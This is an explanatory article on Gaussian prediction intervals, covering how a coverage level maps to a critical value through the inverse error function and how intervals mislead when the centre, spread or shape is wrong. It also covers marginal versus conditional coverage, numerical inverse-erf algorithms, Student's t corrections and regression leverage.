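# Gaussian prediction intervals: turning a coverage level into a critical value, and when the result misleads

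## What a symmetric Gaussian prediction interval asserts

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain one future observation with a stated probability, called the coverage level. For example, a shop might predict with 95% probability that it will sell between 80.4 and 119.6 units of a product next week. Such a range usually extends k standard deviations on either side of the predicted mean, where k is called the critical value. For a coverage level of 95%, the normal (or Gaussian) distribution gives k = 1.96. The shop's predicted mean is 100 units and the standard deviation is 10, so its interval is 100 ± 1.96 × 10.

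Anyone who keeps a record of their intervals and the outcomes can compare the coverage level with the empirical coverage, which is the share of outcomes that fell inside their intervals. Machine-learning papers call this share the prediction interval coverage probability (PICP). Outcomes should fall inside a 90% interval about 90% of the time, "not 30% or 100%" (Otto and Lee, 2026, *‘Wanna Bet?’*).

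The probability applies to each observation separately. Chatfield (1998) warns in *Prediction Intervals* that when a forecaster issues a 95% interval for each month of the coming year, the chance that at least one month falls outside its interval is far above 5%. If the twelve errors were independent, that chance would be 46%.

### Mean, standard deviation and the normal curve

The mean is the ordinary average, and the standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from it. Suppose the shop sold 95 units in each of four weeks and 120 in a fifth. The mean is 100, so the deviations from it are −5 four times and +20 once. Their squares add up to 500, and the average square, called the variance, is 100. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is 10.

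A model's predictive distribution gives the probability that an outcome not yet observed will fall in any given range. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of a distribution lies. The normal distribution is symmetric and bell-shaped, and its mean and standard deviation determine the whole curve. About 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean, 95% within 1.96 and 99.7% within three. If next week's demand follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, its 2.5% quantile is 80.4 and its 97.5% quantile is 119.6, so demand has a 2.5% chance of falling below 80.4 and a 2.5% chance of exceeding 119.6.

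### Confidence and tolerance intervals

Confidence intervals and tolerance intervals are written the same way as prediction intervals but mean different things. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as a population mean. A tolerance interval should contain a stated share of the population. Chatfield notes that some forecasting textbooks call a prediction interval a confidence interval.

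Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo (2021), in *Coverage Intervals*, computed all three from the same sixteen measurements of an iron ore powder, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology packages in 100-gram units as a reference for laboratories. The measurements averaged 67.10% iron, with a standard deviation of 0.47.

- The 95% confidence interval for the mean iron content over all units ran from 66.85 to 67.35.
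- The 95% prediction interval for the single unit that a customer receives ran from 66.07 to 68.14.
- The tolerance interval, which should hold 90% of all units with 95% confidence, ran from 65.95 to 68.25.

Only seven of the sixteen measurements lie inside the confidence interval, while fifteen lie inside the prediction interval. A customer who used the confidence interval to forecast the next unit would be wrong more than half the time.

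The prediction interval is wider because it includes the scatter of the new unit as well as uncertainty about the mean. With m measurements and standard deviation s, the confidence interval extends 2.131 × s × √(1/m) on each side of the average, and the prediction interval extends 2.131 × s × √(1 + 1/m). The factor is 2.131 rather than 1.96 because sixteen values give only a rough estimate of s. The 1/m term represents uncertainty about the mean and shrinks as m grows, but the added 1 represents the new unit's scatter and stays the same. With 1,600 measurements of the same scatter, the laboratory would know the mean to within about 0.02, but the next unit would still vary by about 0.92 either way.

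### Three claims in one interval

A forecaster who publishes "80.4 to 119.6, with 95% probability" is claiming that the forecast of 100 is right on average, that the standard deviation is 10, and that the errors are normally distributed. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true. Chatfield infers the first and third from the formula, because a range symmetric about the forecast presupposes an unbiased forecast and a multiplier taken from the normal distribution presupposes normal errors.

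**Centre.** Suppose demand really averages 110, with the standard deviation and shape as stated. The upper limit is then only 0.96 standard deviations above the true mean, and demand exceeds it 16.9% of the time. Demand falls below the lower limit about once in 650 weeks, so coverage is 83%. Adding 10 to the forecast moves the interval to 90.4–129.6 and restores 95% coverage at the same width. Widening the interval to 73.5–126.5 also gives 95% coverage, but that interval is 35% wider than necessary, and nearly all its misses are still on the high side. Correct empirical coverage therefore does not show that all three claims are true, because an inflated standard deviation can offset a biased centre, as it does here.

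**Scale.** If demand averages 100 as forecast but its true standard deviation is 15, coverage drops to 81%, and the misses split evenly between the two sides. Forecasters easily underestimate the spread when they measure it on the data used to fit the model, since errors on new data are typically larger. Multiplying the interval's width by 1.5 corrects the problem here. If the true standard deviation is instead 5, the interval is twice as wide as it should be and covers 99.99% of outcomes, so the shop holds stock for swings in demand that hardly ever happen.

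**Shape.** The five weeks of sales above have a mean of exactly 100 and a standard deviation of exactly 10. Suppose demand always follows that pattern, with 95 units in four weeks out of five and 120 in the fifth, when a large customer places an order. The interval's centre and scale are both right, yet it misses demand by 0.4 of a unit in every week with a large order, so its coverage is 80%. Better estimates of the mean or standard deviation will not help. The shop needs limits taken from the actual distribution of its demand.

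This example is exaggerated, but its coverage is close to the lowest that a wrong shape alone can produce. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/k² of the probability in any distribution with a finite variance lies k or more standard deviations from the mean. For k = 1.96 that is 26%, so a nominal 95% interval with the right centre and scale has coverage of at least about 74%. Coverage has no such lower limit if the centre or scale is wrong. If demand averaged 150, the interval would contain it in about one week in 800. A wrong shape can also make coverage too high. If demand were equally likely to take any value between 82.7 and 117.3, its standard deviation would again be 10 and the interval would always contain it.

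Real errors depart from the normal curve more subtly. Chatfield tells analysts to look for skewness, where one tail is longer than the other, and heavy tails, where large deviations are more probable than under a normal distribution with the same variance.

### Coverage on average and coverage case by case

Suppose the firm has two shops and issues the same forecast, 100 ± 19.6, for each. Demand in the town-centre shop is steady, with a true standard deviation of 7.6, so the interval covers 99% of its weeks. Demand in the seaside shop depends on the weather, with a true standard deviation of 11.6, so the interval covers 91%. An analyst who pooled the records would find a standard deviation just under 10 and the nominal 95% coverage, and would not notice that the interval misses nine times as often for the seaside shop.

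Statisticians call the pooled figure marginal coverage, and coverage within a given kind of case conditional coverage. If X is what the forecaster knows about a case, Y is the outcome and C(X) is the interval, then marginal coverage is the probability that Y lies in C(X) when both X and Y vary, and conditional coverage is the same probability with X fixed. Marginal coverage depends on the mix of cases. If nine in ten forecasts were for the seaside shop, it would be 91.8%, even though neither shop had changed.

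Marginal coverage can differ greatly from coverage within a group, as an example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows. A doctor tells each patient the range in which their blood pressure should fall after treatment. The ranges may be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, provided that the under-25s are no more than 5% of patients and the ranges are right for enough of the older ones. Marginal coverage also averages over the data from which the forecaster built the interval. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that an unlucky batch of data can produce intervals that miss nearly every future case, even when the method achieves its stated coverage on average over all batches.

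Randahl, Hjort and Williams (2026), in *pintervals*, predicted voter turnout by county in the 2016 US presidential election and put 90% normal intervals around the predictions. They used half the counties to estimate the spread of the errors and the other half to test the intervals, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits. Overall coverage was 90.7%, close to the 90% target, but regional coverage was 95.6% in the Midwest, 93.7% in the Northeast, 88.2% in the South and 85.1% in the West.

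The normal curve probably did not cause that unevenness. Randahl and colleagues also ran standard conformal prediction, which sets the interval's width from the ranked sizes of past errors and assumes no particular shape for their distribution. It gave almost the same pattern, with coverage of 94.9% in the Midwest and 84.7% in the West. When they set the width separately for each region, coverage was between 89.0% and 89.8% in every region. The unevenness therefore came from applying one width to regions whose errors differ. We can't tell from the coverage figures alone whether the errors differ in scale or in centre. The prediction model had no geographic information, so its predictions may well have been too high in some regions and too low in others.

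In medicine, the group with the worst coverage can be the one that matters most. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) forecast biomarkers for people at various stages of Alzheimer's disease, using conformal bands with a 90% target. In one cohort, the bands covered 90.6% of visits by men but 82.5% of visits by the patients with the most severe symptoms. The second figure comes from 40 visits, and covering three more would have raised it to 90%, so it is weak evidence on its own. The average across clinical high-risk groups in two cohorts is stronger evidence. Coverage for these groups fell short by 6.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9), while demographic groups showed no shortfall on average.

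No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every kind of case, whatever the distribution of the data. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that, where X varies continuously, any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length. They also show that a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population, requires intervals about as wide as giving everyone a 99.5% interval. For the shop, with normal errors, the interval would widen from ±19.6 units to ±28.

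These results concern methods that assume nothing about the data, so they don't apply to a Gaussian interval, which assumes a great deal. If the stated mean, standard deviation and shape are right for each case, the interval also has 95% conditional coverage in each case. A reader of "80.4 to 119.6" will naturally assume this stronger guarantee, but it holds only to the extent that the assumptions do.

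### Why the recipe is so common

Chatfield judged that most prediction intervals in practice came from formulas of the form "forecast ± k standard deviations". These formulas are common mainly because fitting the forecasting model already produces the mean and variance they need. Least squares, the standard way to fit a regression, picks the line that minimises the sum of squared errors. The line gives the predicted mean, and the remaining squared errors give a variance. *Estimating Uncertainty*, an online textbook chapter, includes a regression example that produces both the confidence and the prediction interval with a single command.

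Variances are also easy to calculate for forecasts further ahead. Exponential smoothing, which is widely used in stock control, forecasts demand as a weighted average of the latest observation and the previous forecast. If the latest observation has weight a and the one-week-ahead errors have variance σ², the error h weeks ahead has variance σ²(1 + (h − 1)a²). With a = 0.3 and σ = 10, the standard deviation five weeks ahead is 11.7, and the shop's 95% interval becomes 77.1 to 122.9.

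A mean and a variance do not determine an interval, because they leave the shape of the distribution open. The normal assumption supplies the shape. It is usually justified by the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many small independent influences tends towards a normal curve. This justification is weaker when there are fewer influences. The international guide to measurement uncertainty invokes the theorem for results that laboratories calculate from other measured quantities, often only a few. Airspeed from a Pitot tube, for example, depends on just a pressure difference and the density of the air. Stoudt and colleagues call the appeal to the theorem in such cases "mere wishful thinking".

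## Computing the critical value from the coverage level

The shop's interval used k = 1.96 for a coverage level of 95%. To find k for any coverage level p, we work out the probability that a normal outcome lies within k standard deviations of its mean, then solve for the k that makes this probability equal to p. Subtracting the mean from the outcome and dividing by the standard deviation gives a standard normal variable Z, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. So k depends only on p, and the same table of k values works for any mean and standard deviation.

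### From the normal curve to the error function

The height of the standard normal curve at z is φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π). The probability that Z lies between −k and k is the area under the curve between those points. Because the curve is symmetric, this is twice the area from 0 to k:

P(|Z| ≤ k) = (2/√(2π)) ∫₀ᵏ e^(−z²/2) dz

No combination of ordinary functions such as powers, logarithms and exponentials gives this integral exactly. Mathematicians instead gave a name to a very similar one, the error function:

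erf(x) = (2/√π) ∫₀ˣ e^(−t²) dt

J. W. L. Glaisher proposed the name in 1871 because of the function's role in the theory of measurement errors. To get from the first integral to the second, substitute z = √2·t. The exponent z²/2 becomes t², dz becomes √2·dt, and the upper limit k becomes k/√2. The factor in front becomes 2√2/√(2π), which simplifies to 2/√π. Hence

P(|Z| ≤ k) = erf(k/√2)

Setting this equal to p and solving for k gives

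k = √2 · erf⁻¹(p)

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function, which returns the x whose error function is p.

Statistical packages more often supply Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(z) is the probability that Z is at most z, and it equals ½ + ½·erf(z/√2). An interval with coverage p leaves (1 − p)/2 in each tail, so the probability below its upper limit is p + (1 − p)/2, or (1 + p)/2. This gives a second formula for the same number:

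k = Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2)

For p = 0.95, a printed table of the error function is enough to find k by hand. The table gives erf(1.4) = 0.952285, slightly above the target of 0.95. The slope of the error function at t is (2/√π)e^(−t²), or 0.15894 at t = 1.4. Dividing the excess of 0.002285 by the slope gives a correction of 0.01438, so the next guess is 1.4 − 0.01438 = 1.38562. This is Newton's method, which replaces a curve by its tangent and solves for the point where the tangent reaches the target. A second step, from erf(1.38562) = 0.949954, adds 0.00028 and gives 1.38590. Multiplying by √2 gives k = 1.95996, or 1.960 to three decimals.

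### Critical values for common coverage levels

| Coverage level p | Critical value k | Outcomes outside the interval | Probability below the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.674 | 1 in 2 | 75% |
| 68.27% | 1 | 1 in 3.2 | 84.13% |
| 80% | 1.282 | 1 in 5 | 90% |
| 90% | 1.645 | 1 in 10 | 95% |
| 95% | 1.960 | 1 in 20 | 97.5% |
| 95.45% | 2 | 1 in 22 | 97.72% |
| 99% | 2.576 | 1 in 100 | 99.5% |
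| 99.73% | 3 | 1 in 370 | 99.87% |
| 99.9% | 3.291 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.95% |
| 99.99994% | 5 | 1 in 1.74 million | 99.99997% |

The table can also be used to find the coverage level from a critical value. A reader who sees "100 ± 10, one standard deviation" can look up k = 1 and find that about a third of outcomes should fall outside that interval. Older scientific papers often quote a "probable error", which is the half-width of the 50% interval, or 0.674 standard deviations.

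All these values apply only when the standard deviation is known. When a forecaster has estimated it from a small sample, a larger value from Student's t distribution replaces k, as 2.131 did for the sixteen iron ore measurements.

### One-sided limits

A shop that worries only about running out of stock needs only an upper limit. All the permitted misses can then lie above that limit, so the critical value is k = Φ⁻¹(p). For p = 0.95 this is 1.645, so a stock of 116.4 units meets demand in 95% of weeks. The upper end of the two-sided interval, 119.6, would meet it in 97.5% of weeks. The last column of the table gives one-sided levels.

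The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a reference chapter for physicists, makes the same distinction for confidence intervals. A central interval puts half the miss probability in each tail, while an upper or lower limit puts all of it in one tail.

Particle physics also supplies the best-known one-sided threshold. By convention, physicists claim a discovery only when background noise alone would rarely produce so large an effect. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, gives the limit as the area beyond five standard deviations in one tail of the normal curve, which is 3 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 3.5 million. The two-sided figure in the table is twice as large, so the "99.99994% confidence" that popular accounts attach to a discovery is for a two-sided interval. Similarly, *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) gives a probability of 1 in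 32,000 for a one-sided four-sigma fluctuation, half the two-sided probability of 1 in 16,000.

### Common slips and what they cost

The two formulas for k are easy to mix up. Excel's NORM.S.INV, R's qnorm and SciPy's norm.ppf all take the probability below the limit, so a user who wants a two-sided 95% interval has to enter 0.975. Functions named erfinv take 0.95, and the user then has to multiply the result by √2. The table shows how confusing the two conventions changes the shop's 95% interval.

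| Formula used | k | Actual coverage | Shop's interval | Result for p = 68.27% (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √2·erf⁻¹(p), correct | 1.960 | 95% | 80.4–119.6 | 1.00 |
| Φ⁻¹(p) | 1.645 | 90% | 83.6–116.4 | 0.48 |
| erf⁻¹(p) | 1.386 | 83.4% | 86.1–113.9 | 0.71 |
| √2·erf⁻¹((1 + p)/2) | 2.241 | 97.5% | 77.6–122.4 | 1.41 |

Entering 0.95 instead of 0.975 doubles the number of misses, and leaving out √2 more than triples it. The last column is a quick test, because a correct routine returns 1 for a coverage level of 68.27% and none of the faulty ones does.

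Rounding 1.96 up to 2 is much less serious. Ronald Fisher's 1925 textbook, which did much to establish the 95% convention, gave the value as "1.96 or nearly 2". A "two-sigma" interval covers 95.45% of normal outcomes and is 2% wider than a 95% interval. Treating "three sigma" as 99% is a larger error, since a three-sigma interval is 16% wider than a 99% interval.

A wrong k scales the width of the interval without moving its centre, so it affects coverage in the same way as a wrong standard deviation. Using 1.645 instead of 1.960 gives the same interval as understating the standard deviation by 16%. An analyst who knows only that coverage was 90% cannot tell which mistake was made. To find out, the analyst can divide each prediction error by its stated standard deviation. These standardised errors have a standard deviation of 1 if k is wrong, and about 1.19 if the stated standard deviation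 is 16% too small.

### How k changes with the coverage level

The cost of asking for more coverage follows from the equation p = 2Φ(k) − 1. The slope of Φ is the height of the normal curve, so p rises by 2φ(k) for each unit of k, and

dk/dp = 1/(2φ(k)) = √(π/2) · e^(k²/2)

This derivative is 1.6 at a coverage level of 50%, 8.6 at 95%, 35 at 99% and 281 at 99.9%. Near 95%, one more percentage point of coverage adds about 0.09 to k, which widens the shop's interval by 0.9 units on each side. Near 99%, another tenth of a percentage point adds 0.035 to k.

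The same derivative also shows that k doesn't need to be very precise. At 95% coverage, an error of 0.01 in k changes coverage by only 0.12 percentage points, and rounding 1.959964 to 1.96 changes it by less than 0.001 percentage points.

Although its derivative climbs fast, k itself grows very slowly, because each percentage point of coverage is a larger share of the remaining misses at higher levels. At 95% it is a fifth of the misses, and at 99% it is all of them. Wichura (1988), in *Algorithm AS 241*, worked out that a small percentage change in the tail area changes k by at most about 1/k² times that percentage. Cutting the misses by a tenth raises k by roughly 2% at the 95% level and by 0.4% at five standard deviations.

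An approximation for the tail makes the growth rate explicit. For large k the area beyond k is close to φ(k)/k, so

1 − p ≈ 2φ(k)/k

Taking logarithms turns the right-hand side into −k²/2 plus terms that matter less and less as k grows. Dropping those terms leaves

k ≈ √(2 ln(1/(1 − p)))

The approximation is always too high. It gives 2.45 at 95% coverage, where the true value is 1.96, and 5.36 where the true value is 5. However, it correctly shows that k rises with the square root of a logarithm.

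The shop can therefore state much higher coverage with a seemingly modest increase in the interval's width. Going from one miss in 20 to one in a million means 50,000 times fewer misses, but the new interval, 100 ± 48.9, is only 2.5 times as wide. *Inverse Error Function and Inverse Complementary Error Function* (2015), the manual page for a Fortran routine that W. V. Snyder wrote at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, includes test values for much smaller miss probabilities. A miss probability of 10⁻¹⁰ corresponds to 6.5 standard deviations, and one of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to only 21.3.

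Higher coverage requires only a modestly wider interval because the normal curve has very thin tails. Its height is proportional to e^(−z²/2), so each further standard deviation removes a larger share of the remaining misses. Widening the interval from two standard deviations to three on each side makes misses 17 times rarer, from three to four 43 times, and from four to five 110 times. If the real errors have even slightly heavier tails, misses will become rarer much more slowly.

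Extreme coverage levels are also the hardest to check against experience. In a record of 500 forecasts, a 95% interval should miss about 25 times, which is enough to reveal a serious fault. A 99.9% interval should miss about once every 1,000 forecasts. Even if it missed three times as often, there would be a 22% chance of seeing no misses in the 500. The forecaster is relying almost entirely on the normal curve, in a region with hardly any data to support it. Lyons (2014) reports in *Statistical Issues in Searches for New Physics* that statisticians object to the five-sigma rule because nobody knows probability distributions so far into the tails, especially for systematic effects such as a miscalibrated detector.

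An error in the standard deviation also matters more at extreme coverage levels. Lyons describes a six-sigma result that shrinks to three sigma because the physicists underestimated the dominant uncertainty by a factor of two. The one-sided probability of such a fluctuation is then 1 in 741 instead of 1 in a billion, an increase of more than a million times. Underestimating the standard deviation by the same factor raises the miss rate of a 95% interval only from 5% to 33%.

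Physicists keep the five-sigma threshold partly for this reason. Lyons writes that it protects against misjudged systematic effects, among other purposes, and points to the many three- and four-sigma effects that disappeared with more data. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* also describes the threshold as a convention based on experience, not derived from first principles. Used this way, k = 5 is a safety margin, and the 1 in 3.5 million is not a measured error rate.

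### How software computes the inverse

Since the error function has no elementary formula, neither does its inverse. Most software uses a rational approximation, which is one polynomial divided by another, with coefficients chosen to keep the largest error as small as possible. *Rational Chebyshev approximations for the inverse of the error function* (Blair, Edwards and Johnson, 1976) lists sets of such coefficients with relative errors as small as 10⁻²³.

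Wichura's algorithm for computing Φ⁻¹ has two versions, accurate to about seven and sixteen significant figures. For probabilities between 0.075 and 0.925, which serve two-sided coverage levels up to 85%, it uses a ratio of polynomials suited to the middle of the curve. Outside this range, it takes the smaller tail area, computes r = √(−ln(tail area)), and applies one of two other ratios, depending on whether r exceeds 5. The change of variable helps because k grows roughly in proportion to r, so the polynomials only have to fit a gentle curve.

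A 95% interval uses Φ⁻¹(0.975), which falls in the outer range. The tail area is 0.025, so r = √3.68888 = 1.92065. The seven-figure version then gives a numerator of 2.447360 and a denominator of 1.248676, and their ratio is 1.959964.

Another approach improves a cruder approximation with the same Newton steps as in the hand calculation above. The MathWorks (1994) documentation for erfinv, a function in the numerical software MATLAB, describes a rational approximation accurate to about six digits, followed by two Newton steps. Each step roughly squares the error, so two are enough to reach the limit of the computer's arithmetic. Without them, the function ran about three times faster but was much less accurate.

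Speed matters little when computing a single k, but simulations may call the inverse hundreds of millions of times to turn uniform random numbers into normal ones. The usual approach of using different formulas for different input ranges slows this down on graphics processors. These chips run threads in groups of 32, and when threads in a group need different formulas, the whole group runs each of those formulas in turn. The method then in NVIDIA's library had three ranges, and the chance that all 32 random inputs would need only the fastest formula was about 1 in 10,000.

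Giles's *Approximating the erfinv function* replaces the ratios with plain polynomials. The main polynomial uses w = −ln(1 − x²) for an input x and handles 99.7% of random inputs, so only about one group in ten needs a second formula. For x = 0.95, w is 2.3279, the polynomial gives 1.458846, and multiplying by x gives 1.385904, which is the hand-calculated value with one more digit. In a test with inputs spread so that every group needed several of the old formulas, the time for 100 million single-precision values fell from 24 to 8 milliseconds on one processor. When all the inputs in a group were identical, the new method was no faster, and in double precision it was slower. NVIDIA has since based its own erfinv on this software, according to *GPU Computing Gems*.

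The largest error of Giles's single-precision version was about 7 × 10⁻⁷, which would change the coverage of a 95% interval by only about a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point.

Rounding causes problems when p is very close to 1. Standard double-precision numbers just below 1 are spaced 2⁻⁵³ apart, or about 10⁻¹⁶. If the miss probability is 10⁻¹⁷, subtracting it from 1 gives exactly 1, and the inverse error function of 1 is infinite. A developers' report for Apache's open-source numerical library describes a function that failed this way. Given a miss probability x, it computed the inverse from 1 − x, lost accuracy as x approached 2⁻⁵³, and returned infinity for anything smaller. The smallest x it could handle corresponds to k = 8.3 standard deviations, while a routine that works on x directly can reach 38.5.

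Single precision becomes inaccurate at much lower coverage levels. Adjacent numbers just below 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, about a tenth of the two-sided miss probability at five standard deviations, so rounding p to the nearest one can shift k by 0.01.

The remedy is to enter the miss probability, 1 − p, directly into the software as 0.05 or 10⁻²⁰, without ever forming p. The complementary error function, erfc(x) = 1 − erf(x), gives the area outside the interval, so k = √2·erfc⁻¹(1 − p). For Φ⁻¹, Wichura recommends the equivalent step of computing the quantile of the small lower tail and reversing its sign. For a 95% interval, k = −Φ⁻¹(0.025).

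## Estimating the standard deviation and allowing for its error

The critical value 1.96 gives 95% coverage only if the forecaster knows the true mean and standard deviation, but forecasters normally have to estimate both. Student's t distribution accounts exactly for the error in those estimates when the data are a normal sample and the model is right. It doesn't correct a standard deviation that describes the wrong errors, such as those on the data used to fit the model.

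### The next draw from a normal sample

Suppose the shop has n past weeks of sales, all independent draws from one normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. It uses their average, x̄, to forecast next week's sales. Next week's sales vary around μ with variance σ², and the average varies around μ with variance σ²/n. The two are independent, so their variances add, and the forecast error has variance σ²(1 + 1/n).

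To use this, the shop must replace σ with the sample standard deviation s, the square root of the sum of squared deviations divided by n − 1. Dividing by n would underestimate σ on average, because the values lie closer to their own mean than to μ. The squared deviations for the five weeks of sales in the first example add up to 500, so treated as a sample, those weeks give s = √(500/4) ≈ 11.2.

Now divide the forecast error by its estimated standard deviation:

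T = (x_new − x̄) / (s√(1 + 1/n))

T would be normal if s always equalled σ, but s varies from sample to sample. About a quarter of samples of ten give an s below 0.8σ, which inflates T, so large values of T are more common than under the normal curve. William Gosset, a Guinness brewer who published as "Student", worked out the distribution of such ratios in 1908. T follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, as the University of Maryland's *The prediction interval formulas for the next observation from a normal distribution* (2005) shows. If t is the value that |T| stays below with probability p, rearranging gives the interval

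x̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

The errors here are normal, and the extra width from Student's t allows only for the uncertainty in s. Statisticians also use Student's t for a different purpose, to model heavy-tailed errors.

For ten weeks and 95% coverage, t is 2.262 and √1.1 is 1.049, so the multiplier is 2.37. With x̄ = 100 and s = 10, the interval is 100 ± 23.7. A shop that used 1.96 as the multiplier would cover only 90.5% of outcomes, so its miss rate would be 9.5% instead of 5%. Most of the shortfall comes from treating s as exact. Multiplying 1.96 by √1.1 raises coverage only to 91.8%, while using 2.262 without √1.1 raises it to 94.1%.

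| Past observations n | t for 95% | Multiplier t√(1 + 1/n) | Coverage if 1.96 replaces the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.776 | 3.04 | 85.2% |
| 10 | 2.262 | 2.37 | 90.5% |
| 20 | 2.093 | 2.14 | 92.9% |
| 50 | 2.010 | 2.03 | 94.2% |
| 100 | 1.984 | 1.99 | 94.6% |

NIST's *Prediction Limits*, a software manual page, gives a more general formula for the average of m new observations, in which √(1/n + 1/m) replaces √(1 + 1/n). The shop's interval for its average sales over the next four weeks would be 100 ± 13.4. The manual describes the method as fairly robust to non-normal data unless either sample is small. A single future observation is the smallest possible sample, and it doesn't benefit from the central limit theorem, which makes the average of several values closer to normal.

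The 95% is also an average over all the samples the shop might have collected. Zhang and Politis (2021), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees*, show that even when σ is known and only the mean is uncertain, about 68% of samples produce an interval with at least 95% coverage. In the rest, the sample mean is too far from μ. For ten observations, their correction would raise that share to about 90% by extending the interval 2.23σ on each side instead of 2.06σ. Coverage varies more when σ is unknown. One in ten samples of this size has s below 0.68σ, and its t interval covers less than 90% of new values. A forecaster who needs assurance about the one sample at hand should compute a tolerance interval.

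### Regression and leverage

When the forecast comes from a line fitted to a predictor x, the slope is uncertain as well as the average. The interval at a new value x₀ is

ŷ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where ŷ is the line's height at x₀ and x̄ is now the average of the predictor. Fitting a line uses two coefficients, so s² is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − 2, and t has n − 2 degrees of freedom. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* applies the formula to skin cancer mortality and latitude in the United States. At 40 degrees north, the 95% interval for a single location runs from 111 to 189 deaths per 10 million people.

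The last two terms under the square root add up to the leverage of x₀. Leverage grows as x₀ moves away from the predictor's mean, because an error in the slope shifts the fitted line more at the ends of the data than in the middle. Suppose the shop fits a line to ten weeks of sales and temperature. The temperatures average 20 °C, their squared deviations add up to 90, and s is 10 units. The slope has a standard error of 10/√90, or 1.05 units per degree. The interval is ±24.2 units at 20 °C, ±28.2 at 26 °C and ±43.8 at 35 °C. The wider interval at 35 °C reflects uncertainty in the slope but not the possibility that the relationship stops being straight. Penn State restricts the formula to predictor values within the range of the data.

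Leverage also explains why residuals are smaller than errors on new data. Least squares pulls the fit towards every observation it uses, so a residual at a point with leverage L has variance σ²(1 − L). A new observation at the same point has no effect on the fit, and its error has variance σ²(1 + L). The average leverage of the fitted points is the number of coefficients divided by n. With ten coefficients and 40 observations it is 0.25, so the raw residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.87σ and the new errors about 1.12σ. An interval of 1.96 raw residual standard deviations would cover about 87% of new cases at points of average leverage. The regression formula corrects for the smaller residuals through the divisor of s² and for the larger new errors through the leverage term.

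Methods that reuse residuals need a correction too. Zhang and Politis simulated regressions with normal errors and built 95% intervals by resampling the residuals (the bootstrap). With 100 observations, the intervals had at least 95% coverage for only 24% of simulated data sets. The share rose to 81% when they instead resampled leave-one-out errors, which are the errors from predicting each observation with a model fitted to all the others.

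### Residuals compared with errors on new data

These corrections assume that the analyst chose the right model before seeing the data. In time-series work, analysts usually try several models on the same series and keep the one that fits best, so its residuals understate the size of its forecast errors.

Chatfield's chapter uses monthly totals of international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960 to illustrate the problem. The original study, *Time series forecasting with neural networks* (Faraway and Chatfield, 1998), fitted models to the first eleven years and forecast each month of the twelfth, the test year, one month ahead. The standard deviation of the test errors was typically about twice that of the residuals. The table shows five of the models, with the coverage that a nominal 95% interval would have if the errors were normal and their true standard deviation equalled that of the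 test errors.

| Model | Parameters | Residual standard deviation (passengers) | Test standard deviation (passengers) | Implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard seasonal (Box–Jenkins) model | 2 | 9,500 | 18,900 | 67% |
| Small neural network | 6 | 10,200 | 20,400 | 67% |
| Network with the best test forecasts | 11 | 14,100 | 15,500 | 92% |
| Network using all of the last 13 months | 31 | 9,100 | 24,300 | 54% |
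| Same inputs, more hidden units | 61 | 6,700 | 30,600 | 33% |

If the true standard deviation is twice the stated one, the 95% limits lie only 0.98 true standard deviations from the mean instead of 1.96, so coverage falls to 2Φ(0.98) − 1 = 0.67. Using Student's t would raise it only to 68%, because the Box–Jenkins model left 117 degrees of freedom, for which the critical value is 1.98.

An analyst who picked the model with the smallest residual standard deviation would have chosen the 61-parameter network, which forecast worst of the five. Overfitting can't fully explain the larger test errors, because the two-parameter model's errors doubled too. The seasonal swings grew roughly in proportion to passenger numbers, so the same percentage error probably meant a larger absolute error in 1960 than in the early 1950s. The test figures are root mean square errors, so biased forecasts would also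 raise them. With only twelve test months the ratios are imprecise, but chance alone would raise a root mean square error above 1.4 times its true value only about 2.5% of the time.

Other series have the same problem. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* (1987) covers 1,001 series. In most of them, the intervals missed the actual values about as often as they should on the fitted data, but much more often in forecasting.

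### A model's formula for several steps ahead

Residuals from one-step forecasts don't directly give the spread of errors five or ten steps ahead. A time-series model supplies a formula for the error variance h steps ahead, such as the σ²(1 + (h − 1)a²) given earlier for exponential smoothing. Some forecasters use hσ² for every method, but Chatfield warns against this because that formula holds only for a random walk, where each value equals the last plus an independent shock. For the shop's forecast five weeks ahead, with a = 0.3 and σ = 10, using hσ² gives a standard deviation of 22.4, while the exponential smoothing formula gives 11.7.

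Even the right formula usually treats the fitted parameters as exact. freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) contrasts this with ordinary regression, where the standard interval includes parameter error. Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, measured the effect in a simulation. They generated quarterly series with normal errors from a seasonal smoothing model and fitted the same model, so its form was correct. Intervals that treated the estimates as exact reached on average 68% of their nominal coverage with 16 observations, 83% with 36 and 92% with 72. When the intervals also allowed for a range of plausible parameter values, the figures were 89%, 91% and 95%.

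Chatfield considers parameter error a minor problem in series longer than about 50 observations. The simulation partly supports this. With 72 observations the median result was 96% of nominal coverage, so most of the shortfall came from a minority of cases with much lower coverage. But many businesses have less than the eighteen years of data needed for 72 quarterly observations.

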